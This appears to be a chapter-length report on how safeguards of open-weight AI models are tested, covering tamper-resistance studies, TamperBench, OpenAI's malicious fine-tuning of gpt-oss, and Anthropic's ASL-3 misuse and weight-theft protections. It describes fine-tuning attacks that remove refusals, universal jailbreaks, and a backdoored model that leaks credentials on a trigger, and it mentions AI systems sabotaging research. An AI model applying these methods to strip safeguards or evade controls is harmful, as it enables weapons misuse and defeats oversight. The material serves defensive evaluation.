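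A later evaluation used the published TAR model, the original code and three of the original attacks, each 1,000 steps long. It ran each attack five times and changed only the random seed, which sets the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45 per cent. In the new runs, the best result for every attack was above 60 per cent, close to the undefended model's score. An attacker whose first run fails can start another, so the best of five runs is a fairer test of the defence than one run.

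Qi and colleagues then made a small change to the training schedule, and the attack succeeded consistently. They suspect that TAR had worked partly by making the first few training steps unstable and had left much of the forbidden knowledge in place. Two other results support this. Fine-tuning the model on text about general biology, which TAR was never meant to remove, largely restored its score on the forbidden questions. An earlier version of the TAR model scored above 45 per cent without any tampering when the testers put the questions in the model's standard chat format. Athalye and colleagues had found a similar pattern in image classifiers, where the defences disrupted the usual attack but left the weakness in place.

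The way the original paper reported its results also hid a problem. Both teams found that LoRA fine-tuning got past TAR, but only 2 of the 28 attacks used LoRA. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 25 per cent and two raise it to 60. An attacker would use one of the two that work, but the average would be only 27.5 per cent, which makes the safeguard look successful.

Tamirisa and colleagues found two errors in their own work. Some training data meant to be harmless contained the forbidden material, and the weakness to the chat format disappeared once they removed it. A standard software library had also overridden their random seeds, so their test attacks presented the examples in orders already used to train the defence. After correcting this, they too found that results varied at 1,000 steps, but they report steady protection up to 500 steps against nearly all their attacks. They now claim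 resistance to "hundreds of steps".

The re-examination refuted the 5,000-step claim, but its 1,000-step runs didn't test the smaller claim about 500 steps. That smaller claim still has exceptions, because the revised paper reports uneven protection against LoRA-style methods and at some training speeds. Qi and colleagues also report that the corrected model became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

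### One safeguard, three budgets

Whether "TAR resists fine-tuning" is true depends on the attacker's training budget:

| Attacker's budget | Evidence from the biosecurity tests | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | An average score of 35.2% after attacks that mostly lasted 500 steps | For most of the fine-tuning methods tested, but not reliably for LoRA |
| 1,000 steps | A score above 60% in the best of five runs, for each of three attacks | No |
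| 10,000 steps | The attacker can stop after 1,000 steps | No |

The 500-step results are relevant to an attacker with only 100 steps, because the larger budget includes the smaller one.

Qi and colleagues compare such claims to the ratings on burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Nobody takes it to mean that the safe can't be opened. An equivalent rating for TAR might be that it withstands most of the tested fine-tuning methods for 500 steps.

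The label would also have to specify whether the budget covers one run or all of them. Five runs of 1,000 steps total 5,000 steps, the same as in TAR's original claim, but they give the attacker five chances at a favorable order of examples.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model never learns something, an attacker has to teach it from scratch. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by removing weapons-related biology from the data before training began, much as Moonshot later did with security material for Kimi K3.1 Pro. They made a list of 6,178 technical terms and flagged any document containing at least two of them. The stronger of their two filters removed every flagged document, about 8.4 per cent of the main training set. The weaker one used an AI classifier in the final stage of training to keep some documents flagged unnecessarily. Filtering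 added less than 1 per cent to the computing required.

They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data, and found that filtering did not reduce ability in unrelated subjects. To attack the models, they fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology papers the filters had removed, which took up to 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas attackers can typically undo safeguards added after the main training within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary text undid one such safeguard, circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own activations on harmful material. The same kind of fine-tuning did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

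These models had little dangerous knowledge to begin with. On the questions that were hardest to guess, the unfiltered model scored only 43.2 per cent, 18 points above chance, and the filtered models scored around 34 per cent before any attack. A much larger model might relearn the material faster from its knowledge of related science. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* notes that no rigorous studies have examined how tamper resistance changes with model size.

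O'Brien and colleagues compare their attack with earlier ones and report that it was the largest by several measures, though steps exaggerate the difference. The number of examples a model processes is

examples = steps × batch size.

Their attack used batches of 16, so 10,000 steps covered 160,000 examples. Qi and colleagues used batches of up to 64, so 1,000 steps could cover 64,000. The attack with ten times as many steps may therefore have processed only 2.5 times as many examples. A training budget is hard to interpret unless it includes the batch size and the length and content of the examples.

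O'Brien and colleagues conclude that 10,000 steps are "not a very large amount". The attack used about 0.06 per cent as many tokens as the original training, and the forum post estimates that it cost about $200. Anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more for little extra money. Good training data may be a bigger obstacle, because WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. An attacker would not have to pay for the tests, but would need more hazardous material than WMDP contains, which might be harder to assemble.

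Filtering is a weak defence when the attacker supplies the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and put the summary of a relevant paper in the prompt. The filtered models answered well because they could read the answer there. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who already has the right paper may not need the model, so this weakness may add little to what an attacker can do. That is a good reply for the questions they used, which they designed to be trivial for a non-expert who has the summary. It is less convincing for an attacker who has a hundred papers and can't work out how to combine them, a case the experiment did not test.

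Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. Earlier researchers filtered toxic and harmful text out of the training data of smaller models, but those models were no more reliably resistant to fine-tuning. A model needs few special facts to be abusive or to agree to a harmful request. A claim based on filtering should therefore describe what the model does not know, without implying that the model will refuse.

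### A weak attack and a strong one

Defences have been difficult to compare because each paper chose its own attacks. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 with published defences. The attacker has full access to weights and activations and tries 40 combinations of settings for each attack. The benchmark keeps the most harmful result among those that reduce the model's general ability by no more than 10 per cent. Without that limit, the search can select useless models. For example, one attack on Qwen3-8B cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from 59 to 18 per cent.

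StrongREJECT, the benchmark FAR.AI used for fine-tuned models, scores harmfulness from 0 to 1. Each of the 21 models scored at least 0.74 under the attack that made it most harmful. The most effective method overall combined harmful training examples with a jailbreak, as FAR.AI's attack on GPT-4o had done. Changing the activations had comparatively little effect on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Training on harmless data also made models more harmful, though less than deliberate attacks did. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as those with 8 billion.

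Hossain and colleagues also tested some defences against a much weaker attacker, who trains for at most 64 steps on data that is only 2 per cent harmful. With well-chosen settings, a defence called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, harmfulness was 0.82 or higher with every version of the defences in this comparison. Evaluators could therefore accurately report that Booster nearly eliminates harmful answers or that it hardly helps, depending on which attacker they tested.

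The weak attack is still worth testing because its training data, which is 98 per cent harmless, resembles what a careless business might use. A safeguard that survives this attack prevents accidents, but it does not protect a published model from deliberate misuse, because an attacker is not limited to 64 steps.

TamperBench covers refusals and excludes models that lack the dangerous knowledge, so its results do not contradict those for models trained on filtered data. According to a 2025 review cited by Hossain and colleagues, developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best defences last several hundred. TamperBench's results fit this wider pattern.

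### Testing with more access than the attacker has

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing AI models against stronger attacks than developers expect, including models that customers can reach only through prompts. If an evaluator who can alter the model still fails to get harmful help from it, the developer has better reason to trust that it will withstand prompts nobody has thought of yet.

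To test whether this works in practice, Che and colleagues applied eight methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight snapshots from each method and added a published TAR model, for 65 models. They attacked each model with five prompt methods and six kinds of tampering. The developers of the defences had not trained against these prompt attacks, so the attacks could stand in for unforeseen ones.

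On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. AISI then supplied a private prompt attack that most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Tampering therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can achieve, but not a guaranteed upper limit. The result is also less general than it may appear, because nearly all 65 models were snapshots from eight training runs on the same base model.

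The scores for the best snapshot of some of the methods show how cautious the estimate is:

| Defence | WMDP biology score, no attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting, a form of circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU, which disrupts activations on the forbidden topic | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

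TAR held up best against tampering, but the output of the model trained with it often lacked basic fluency. Every method that kept the model useful lost more than 30 percentage points within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

One objection, based on the second row, is that 28 per cent is the relevant score when a company hosts the model and lets customers only send prompts. The company's filters may reduce the risk further. The 66 per cent figure applies to an attacker with more access than those customers have. A regulator who relied on it could reject a well-hosted model, or conclude that representation rerouting is nearly worthless even though it stopped almost all the prompt attacks.

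The objection is right about the size of the risk, but the test is still useful. A score of 66 per cent shows that the knowledge is still in the model, where a thief could recover it and a better jailbreak might reach it. Milder tampering also helps to predict how well prompt attacks will work. Across the 65 models, the results of pruning (deleting some of the weights) and of fine-tuning on harmless text rose and fell with those of the prompt attacks, including AISI's. Che and colleagues used four test results to predict a model's worst performance against prompts. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.83 when the four included tampering results and 0.77 when they did not. The gain is modest, and they found no clear correlation in a separate experiment on refusals, which had only nine models.

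An evaluator with extra access should report the results from prompt attacks and from tampering separately, especially because almost every useful model so far has failed the tampering tests.

The objection doesn't apply to a developer who plans to publish the weights, because attackers will then have the same access as the evaluator. Even so, Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before their open release included no tampering attacks.

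## Attackers who hold the weights: OpenAI's gpt-oss

Meta tested Llama 2 mainly through prompts before releasing the weights in July 2023. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticise the testing of two later open-weight releases, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, on similar grounds. The developers reported how often these models refused unsafe prompts, but that figure describes only the version they released. NTIA, a US government agency, pointed out in 2024 that someone who removes a model's safeguards can also share the altered copy, so other people can misuse it without retraining anything. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that developers had historically ignored the problem.

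OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5, 2025. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it, then measured the result. They call this malicious fine-tuning.

In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the released model scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After retraining, it scored above the human expert baseline of 20 per cent. A report based only on the first score would have shown that the model refused the questions, but almost nothing about its ability to answer them.

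### Acting as the attacker

Wallace and colleagues describe an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a large computing budget (they suggest seven figures in dollars). The attacker can do substantial extra training on gpt-oss but lacks the expertise and computing power to build a comparable model from scratch.

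OpenAI's researchers first put gpt-oss through another round of reinforcement learning, rewarding it for complying with unsafe prompts. This brought its refusal rate close to zero. With a little adjustment, this kind of training did not reduce the model's scores on general benchmarks.

For biology, the researchers also trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, because browsing had raised earlier models' scores on similar tests. They combined public question sets with OpenAI's own biology data. They had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert errors into laboratory protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them. In early experiments, the model had trailed human experts most at finding such errors.

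For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools and could browse the web, except for sites that might give away the solutions. OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. It did not release either retrained model.

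### How the retrained models scored

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained models with o3. In biology, they also compared them with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), and they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what someone could get by jailbreaking it.

| Test | Human expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
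|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | 20%; gpt-oss above | Below | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on biology knowledge | 80%; gpt-oss below | One point above | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published lab protocols | 54%; gpt-oss below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4%; gpt-oss below | Below | Clearly above all three |
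| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | No overall score | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Not measured | Three points below | Not compared |
| Five simulated networks | Not measured | Both at zero without hints | Not compared |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) ranks o3 first on the multiple-choice questions too. Its figures differ slightly from those of Wallace and colleagues because they tested a version of gpt-oss saved shortly before the release version, which the card covers.

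Retraining helped much less in cybersecurity than in biology. The original model had never refused a task in the cyber tests, so removing refusals gained nothing. The model did not try to browse in 74 per cent of cases, and browsing found something useful in only 4 per cent. Most failures came from mismanaging time limits, using tools badly or abandoning approaches that were working, problems that have little to do with hacking.

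An attacker can also run the same model many times. Wallace and colleagues estimated how far that would go by fitting this curve to the capture-the-flag results:

share solved after k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α).

Here p is the success rate of a single try and α measures how independent the tries are. If α is 1, the tries are fully independent, and if it is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes. In a hypothetical case where p is 10 per cent and α is 0.5, a hundred tries are equivalent to only ten independent ones, so the chance of at least one success is about 65 per cent instead of nearly 100.

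On OpenAI's data, the curve implies that solving 75 per cent of the professional challenges takes 367 tries. A well-funded attacker could afford that many when searching public code for flaws on a private machine. On a live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention.

### Below o3, and so below "High"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets a threshold called High. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help that they could not get elsewhere towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the experiments and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after malicious fine-tuning.

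Much of the support for this comes from the comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High. If G is the ability of the retrained gpt-oss, O that of o3, and H the threshold, the argument is

G ≤ O < H.

In cybersecurity, both steps look sound for mid-2025. None of the models OpenAI tested could get through even an easy simulated network without help. In biology, G and O are very close, and they were about equal on SecureBio's tests, so the conclusion there depends on how far O was below H.

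METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and reviewed OpenAI's methods, describes o3 as close to the threshold. It reports that o3 beat the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added after outside reviewers commented on its plans, gives some further support for placing o3 below the threshold, since o3 fell short of the experts there too. But both tests involve finding errors in lab protocols, so that placement depends heavily on one skill.

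In July 2025, OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT agent, which can browse and carry out tasks online, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues used o3 as their closed-model baseline, so their comparison does not show how close the retrained gpt-oss came to a model OpenAI considered High.

G ≤ O compares the two models' abilities, so their risks could differ even if it holds. OpenAI's system-level safeguards cover o3 but not a downloaded copy of gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor.

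### What the attacker still lacked

OpenAI's attacker is much stronger than one who only sends prompts, but still has limits. The limit on the computing budget is slightly odd, because the upper end of the stated seven-figure range would pay for a training run like that of gpt-oss-120b. According to the model card, that run took 2.1 million hours on H100 graphics processors, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The main barriers to training from scratch must therefore be expertise, data and the cost of failed experiments. A government could overcome all of these, although it would then have less need of gpt-oss. OpenAI left estimates of the cost of malicious fine-tuning for later work.

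Wallace and colleagues gave the attacker OpenAI's best internal reinforcement learning methods and datasets that few outsiders could have assembled. They note that a novice would probably lack the expertise to build some of the biology data. But the attacker's cyber training set was small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

Wallace and colleagues also did not restore the knowledge that OpenAI had tried to leave out. Before the main training, OpenAI had filtered out hazardous biology material and cut several biology datasets by about half. To test whether this mattered, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. The two did about equally well in biology, which suggests that the cuts gave little protection and that an attacker would gain little by reversing them. This evidence is indirect,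 and the researchers accept that further training on the missing documents might have produced a more capable model.

OpenAI used basic tools and did not try having several AI agents divide up a task, which had given other researchers better results. It tried letting the model choose among several possible next steps and training it on another model's successful solutions, but neither improved the cyber results by more than four points.

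The term "worst-case" therefore overstates what the experiments showed. They found the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that one capable team could produce with its chosen methods, but a better attack may exist. OpenAI acknowledges this for the capture-the-flag results in its model card, where it describes them as likely "lower bounds on model capability".

METR identified another gap, which more computing power would not close. OpenAI's threat model excludes help from a better-resourced organisation. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and publishes the new weights. A malicious user could then start from that version without needing the start-up's money or expertise. This seems realistic, because people often publish modified versions of open-weight models.

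### What the reviewers asked for

OpenAI showed its plans to METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang before it finished the experiments. The three made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as urgent.

Several of these changes made the simulated attacker stronger or the tests harder. OpenAI added training data on protocol errors and tried a more elaborate setup for the cyber agent. It created TroubleshootingBench from protocols that could not be found online, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It also separated tasks the model refused from tasks it could not do. METR had asked for a clearer account of the attacker's computing power, expertise and data, and OpenAI's paper now has a section on the threat model.

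OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations. It declined to use the more elaborate agent setup on every test because it expected little gain. One reviewer wanted to drop ProtocolQA from the risk thresholds because it was too unlike real laboratory work, but OpenAI thought this would leave a major gap. OpenAI also declined to compare how refusals affect open and closed models, saying that closed models rarely refused the harmless questions that made up most of the tests.

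OpenAI says it adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR's table adds up to 8. The difference is probably the request for clear criteria for High, which METR considers only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see how well the retrained model did on each test, but not what score would have stopped the release.

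The reviewers also had a narrow role. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether to release the weights. METR's involvement is good evidence that the experiments improved, but it is not an endorsement of the release.

### Risk compared with what is already public

OpenAI also claimed that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. This is a claim about added risk, R₁ − R₀, like Anthropic's argument about the Fable 5 jailbreak. Here R₀ is an attacker's chance of causing the harm without gpt-oss, and it can rise whenever another developer publishes a model. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. When Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the assessment, OpenAI added them to the comparison and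 found that they were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. If OpenAI had published before those two models appeared, the same gpt-oss scores would have supported a higher estimate of added risk.

The comparison was unequal, but mostly in a cautious direction. OpenAI retrained only its own model and ran the others without browsing on its internal tests, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them and overstated what gpt-oss added. This unequal treatment is a weaker explanation for the TroubleshootingBench result, because the original gpt-oss, without any malicious fine-tuning, also beat the three rivals there by a statistically significant margin. OpenAI's statement that another open model came close on most evaluations allows for this exception and does not imply that gpt-oss added nothing.

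Much larger open-weight models have appeared since gpt-oss, whose larger version has 117 billion parameters. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (August 2026) includes DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion, Kimi K2.6 with 1.04 trillion and GLM 5.2 with 744 billion. Size is a poor measure of danger, and the study did not test hacking or biology. AISI's cyber results are more direct evidence. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed attacks on two simulated networks, whereas in 2025 OpenAI found no model that could complete an attack on any of its five networks without help. The networks were different, but an attacker choosing an open-weight model for hacking today would have little reason to choose gpt-oss.

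OpenAI's claim of low added risk has probably become more accurate over time, at least in cybersecurity. Its claim about the High threshold has become less certain, because attackers now have better training methods and stronger models to learn from. This uncertainty matters less because the same attackers could start from one of those stronger models instead.

The greater problem arises when every developer reasons this way. Suppose each new model may score up to 4 points above the best existing open-weight model, which is about the lead SecureBio measured over DeepSeek. After ten such releases, the best open-weight model could score 40 points higher, although no single release had added more than 4. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small advances could bring open-weight models to High or beyond without any clear jump, and say that developers should therefore consider absolute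 risk as well.

### Inkling, a year later

The AI company Thinking Machines released the weights of its Inkling model in July 2026. Two weeks later, the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explained how it had assessed the risk. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the model to bring out its worst-case capabilities. The attacker in this assessment can therefore retrain the model, as in OpenAI's. FAR.AI ran the outside tests of weapons-related and cyber abilities.

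Thinking Machines mainly asked whether Inkling would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models, and concluded that it probably would not. The company considers staying behind the most dangerous models already available "important but not sufficient". A less capable model can still add risk if it is easier to use, so the company also looked at how easy Inkling is to customise and at its ability to handle images and sound. OpenAI had said that ease of fine-tuning might affect added risk, but it considered only test scores.

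The two companies reached similar conclusions against different baselines. By July 2026, "existing open-weight models" included a year of releases after gpt-oss, so a model could pass Thinking Machines' test with abilities that would have made it fail OpenAI's comparison in 2025. An absolute threshold would not shift as new models came out. There is no agreed rule for choosing between a relative baseline and an absolute threshold. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

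Earlier releases can also help developers build later models. Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5, in Inkling's final training phase, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Part of the harm or benefit of a release comes through the models that others train with its help, and a developer who asks only what its own model adds to those already available will miss this.

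Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages. A developer might begin with a monitored API, then offer hosted fine-tuning, and publish the weights only when the evidence supports it. At each hosted stage, the developer can see how people misuse the model and can still stop them. This evidence is limited, though, because customers who know that the host is watching may behave differently from people with a private copy.

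### When the company running the model is the target

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for businesses that run open-weight models themselves. Scovetta (2026) announced it on Microsoft's security blog in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The guidance covers 30 types of risk in five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human and AI interaction, and bias. It mainly covers harm to or through the business that runs the model, whereas OpenAI was worried about a criminal who downloads a model to attack somebody else.

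One of the attackers in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) alters a model before a business receives it. Markovic describes a demonstration in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open-weight model. The model handed over a project's login credentials when it encountered a particular trigger. Someone who did not know the trigger could test such a model for a long time without noticing anything wrong.

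Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore advise businesses to "establish provenance before behavior". They recommend using a cryptographic signature to check that the file is the one the developer published, and recording a missing signature as an unresolved risk. This is sensible advice against tampering in transit, but it gives no protection if the original developer planted the backdoor. A signature also does not stop a criminal from retraining the model.

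The guidance also applies to people who use the business's AI system but have no direct access to the model. *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), from the data and AI company Scale AI, applies the framework to NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Its example is an analyst at a defence agency who uses a model on a network with no outside connection. The agency holds the weights, but the analyst can only send prompts.

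Scale AI gave one of the Nemotron models more safety training and tested it with 500 dangerous prompts. With reasoning switched on, the model's risk score fell from 25.8 to 15.3 (lower is better), but its rate of refusing harmless requests rose from 8 to 12.5 per cent. This evidence is relevant to the agency because no outside provider filters its analysts' prompts. It would be weak evidence for NVIDIA's decision to publish the weights, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the new refusals with further training.

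## Stolen weights: Anthropic's ASL-3 report

OpenAI tested gpt-oss against attackers who have the weights because it was about to publish them. A company that keeps its weights private usually tests the product with its filters, which someone who stole the weights would not face. Its claims about misuse therefore depend on nobody stealing the weights.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers both claims, with one part on misuse through the product and another on theft of the model's weights. Anthropic published it in May alongside Claude Opus 4, its first model released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 is a set of protections from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed these protections but could not rule it out.

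According to a footnote in the policy, the misuse tests may be "difficult or impossible" to pass if Anthropic releases the weights or lets untrusted users fine-tune the model without moderation. The same would apply if someone stole the weights, which is how the two parts are connected.

### Misuse through the product

The assumed attacker is a person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Anthropic withheld specific scenarios to avoid encouraging attempts. Experts told the company that such projects take a long time and that an AI model would mostly help through repeated conversations. The protections are therefore not meant to stop someone from getting a single, widely available fact, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

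This is why Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks. Suppose a project needs 200 answers, and an ordinary jailbreak takes two hours to find and works for one question. The attacker would spend 400 hours and risk detection 200 times. With a universal jailbreak, one search is enough for most of the questions.

In a companion report on its safeguards, Anthropic describes the most worrying jailbreaks as those that extract detailed and accurate information "for the majority of questions within a domain". A jailbreak that works on 40 per cent of questions falls outside this definition but could still matter, because Anthropic's experts said that weapons projects often have one or more bottleneck steps, and an attacker stuck at one may need only a few good answers.

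The main protection is a set of classifiers on requests and answers. At launch they covered only biological weapons, although the attacker in the threat model might want any of the four kinds. Anthropic tested the classifiers with its own attackers and with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for universal jailbreaks that work on a set of test questions. The bounty before launch tested the new classifiers on an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic says it fixed the small number of potentially effective jailbreaks found in the tests. It aimed to fix later ones within days or weeks.

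The policy requires tests to show that attackers "with realistic access levels and resources" are highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help. It does not specify the level of access, the number of hours or the pass mark, all of which a complete claim would state.

Anthropic has since automated some of this testing. It aimed to develop an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September.

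All these tests assume that the classifiers are on. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that they had been off for everyone using its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers were off from May 2025 to April 2026 and that about 50,000 people had this access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the least capable attackers in Anthropic's weapons threat models. An attacker working as a contractor would not have needed a jailbreak or the weights to avoid the classifiers. The ASL-3 report had described exemptions from the classifiers only for organisations that Anthropic itself had checked.

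### Which thieves the standard covers

The theft part of the report promises that Anthropic is "highly protected" against most attackers who try to steal the weights, and the policy lists who they are:

| Type of attacker | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals and activists | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime and terrorist groups | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from undisclosed software flaws |
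| Companies | Corporate espionage teams | None listed separately |
| States | State-sponsored groups using broad, untargeted attacks | State-sponsored programmes that target Anthropic specifically |
| Insiders | Employees with no access to systems that process the weights | Employees who have that access or can request it, and insiders working for a state |

Anthropic calls the excluded employees "sophisticated insiders" but defines them by their access, not their skill. The term therefore covers a junior engineer who can request an hour's access, but not an expert hacker in the sales department without such access.

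Anthropic excludes targeted state programmes and the ten or so strongest non-state groups because it expects tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This argument is reasonable for a state that already has a weapons programme, but it doesn't cover a state that steals the weights and then loses them, sells them or gives them to a group without one.

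The company added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. One requires an employee who needs the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Copying a 1-terabyte model takes a little over two hours at 1 gigabit per second, but about nine days at a hundredth of that speed, which gives the security team much longer to notice. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and expected to tighten them.

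### A change eight days before the release

Anthropic widened the exclusion of insiders eight days before it released Opus 4. The previous version of the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, effective May 14, 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state. In its public version history, Anthropic calls the change "a minor revision" to a footnote.

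Critics doubted that it was minor. Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes weights or how many employees could get access to one, which might be a large share of its technical staff. The critics also pointed out that criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. If the standard does not cover what an employee can do, it probably does not cover a criminal using that employee's account.

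The second-person approval rule partly resolves this objection, because one hijacked account should not be enough to reach the weights. But the same rule should stop most employees acting alone. If it works well, Anthropic had little need to exclude them from its promise and gave up little protection by doing so. Otherwise, the promise about organised crime is also in doubt.

Critics suspected from the timing that Anthropic's security had not met the old wording. They had no direct evidence of a breach, and they acknowledged other possible explanations, such as temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep.

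Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog, reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Its main worry about weapons was that large numbers of people would get a model without safeguards, and it considered a universal jailbreak a more likely cause of this than theft. Anthropic judged that employees made little difference to the risk because few would be capable of theft. The other danger ASL-3 security was meant to address was AI that automates AI research. There, Anthropic was mainly concerned about sabotage by the AI systems themselves, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

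The critics partly accepted the argument about weapons but thought it ignored what could happen after a theft. Rivals may steal a valuable model for commercial reasons, and it may then spread. The critics found the argument about AI research much weaker, because a less careful developer could steal such a model and use it to speed up its own work, and because ASL-3 security had to be adequate for every model up to the next threshold, including ones far more capable than Opus 4.

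### RAND's scale of attackers

The research institute RAND offers a way to compare such promises. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five levels of attacker by the resources behind a single operation:

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One capable person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
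| 3 | Cybercrime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading cyber institution, standard operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable institutions, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these attacker levels. A company at SL3 can probably stop attackers up to level 3. A level 1 attacker might be a student who spends a weekend trying leaked staff passwords, and SL1 requires little more than ordinary good practice, such as a second login step. At level 5, an intelligence agency might spend years recruiting an employee and tampering with hardware bound for the data centre. RAND's measures for SL5 include completely isolated networks and hardware built to protect the weights. *Anthropic Unveils RSP Version 3 with Major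 AI Safety Overhaul* (Kim, 2026) reports that Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible".

The ASL-3 scope is closest to RAND's SL3, but does not match it exactly. It includes organised cybercrime but excludes insiders with access to the weights, although RAND puts both at that level. It also excludes the targeted state operations at levels 4 and 5.

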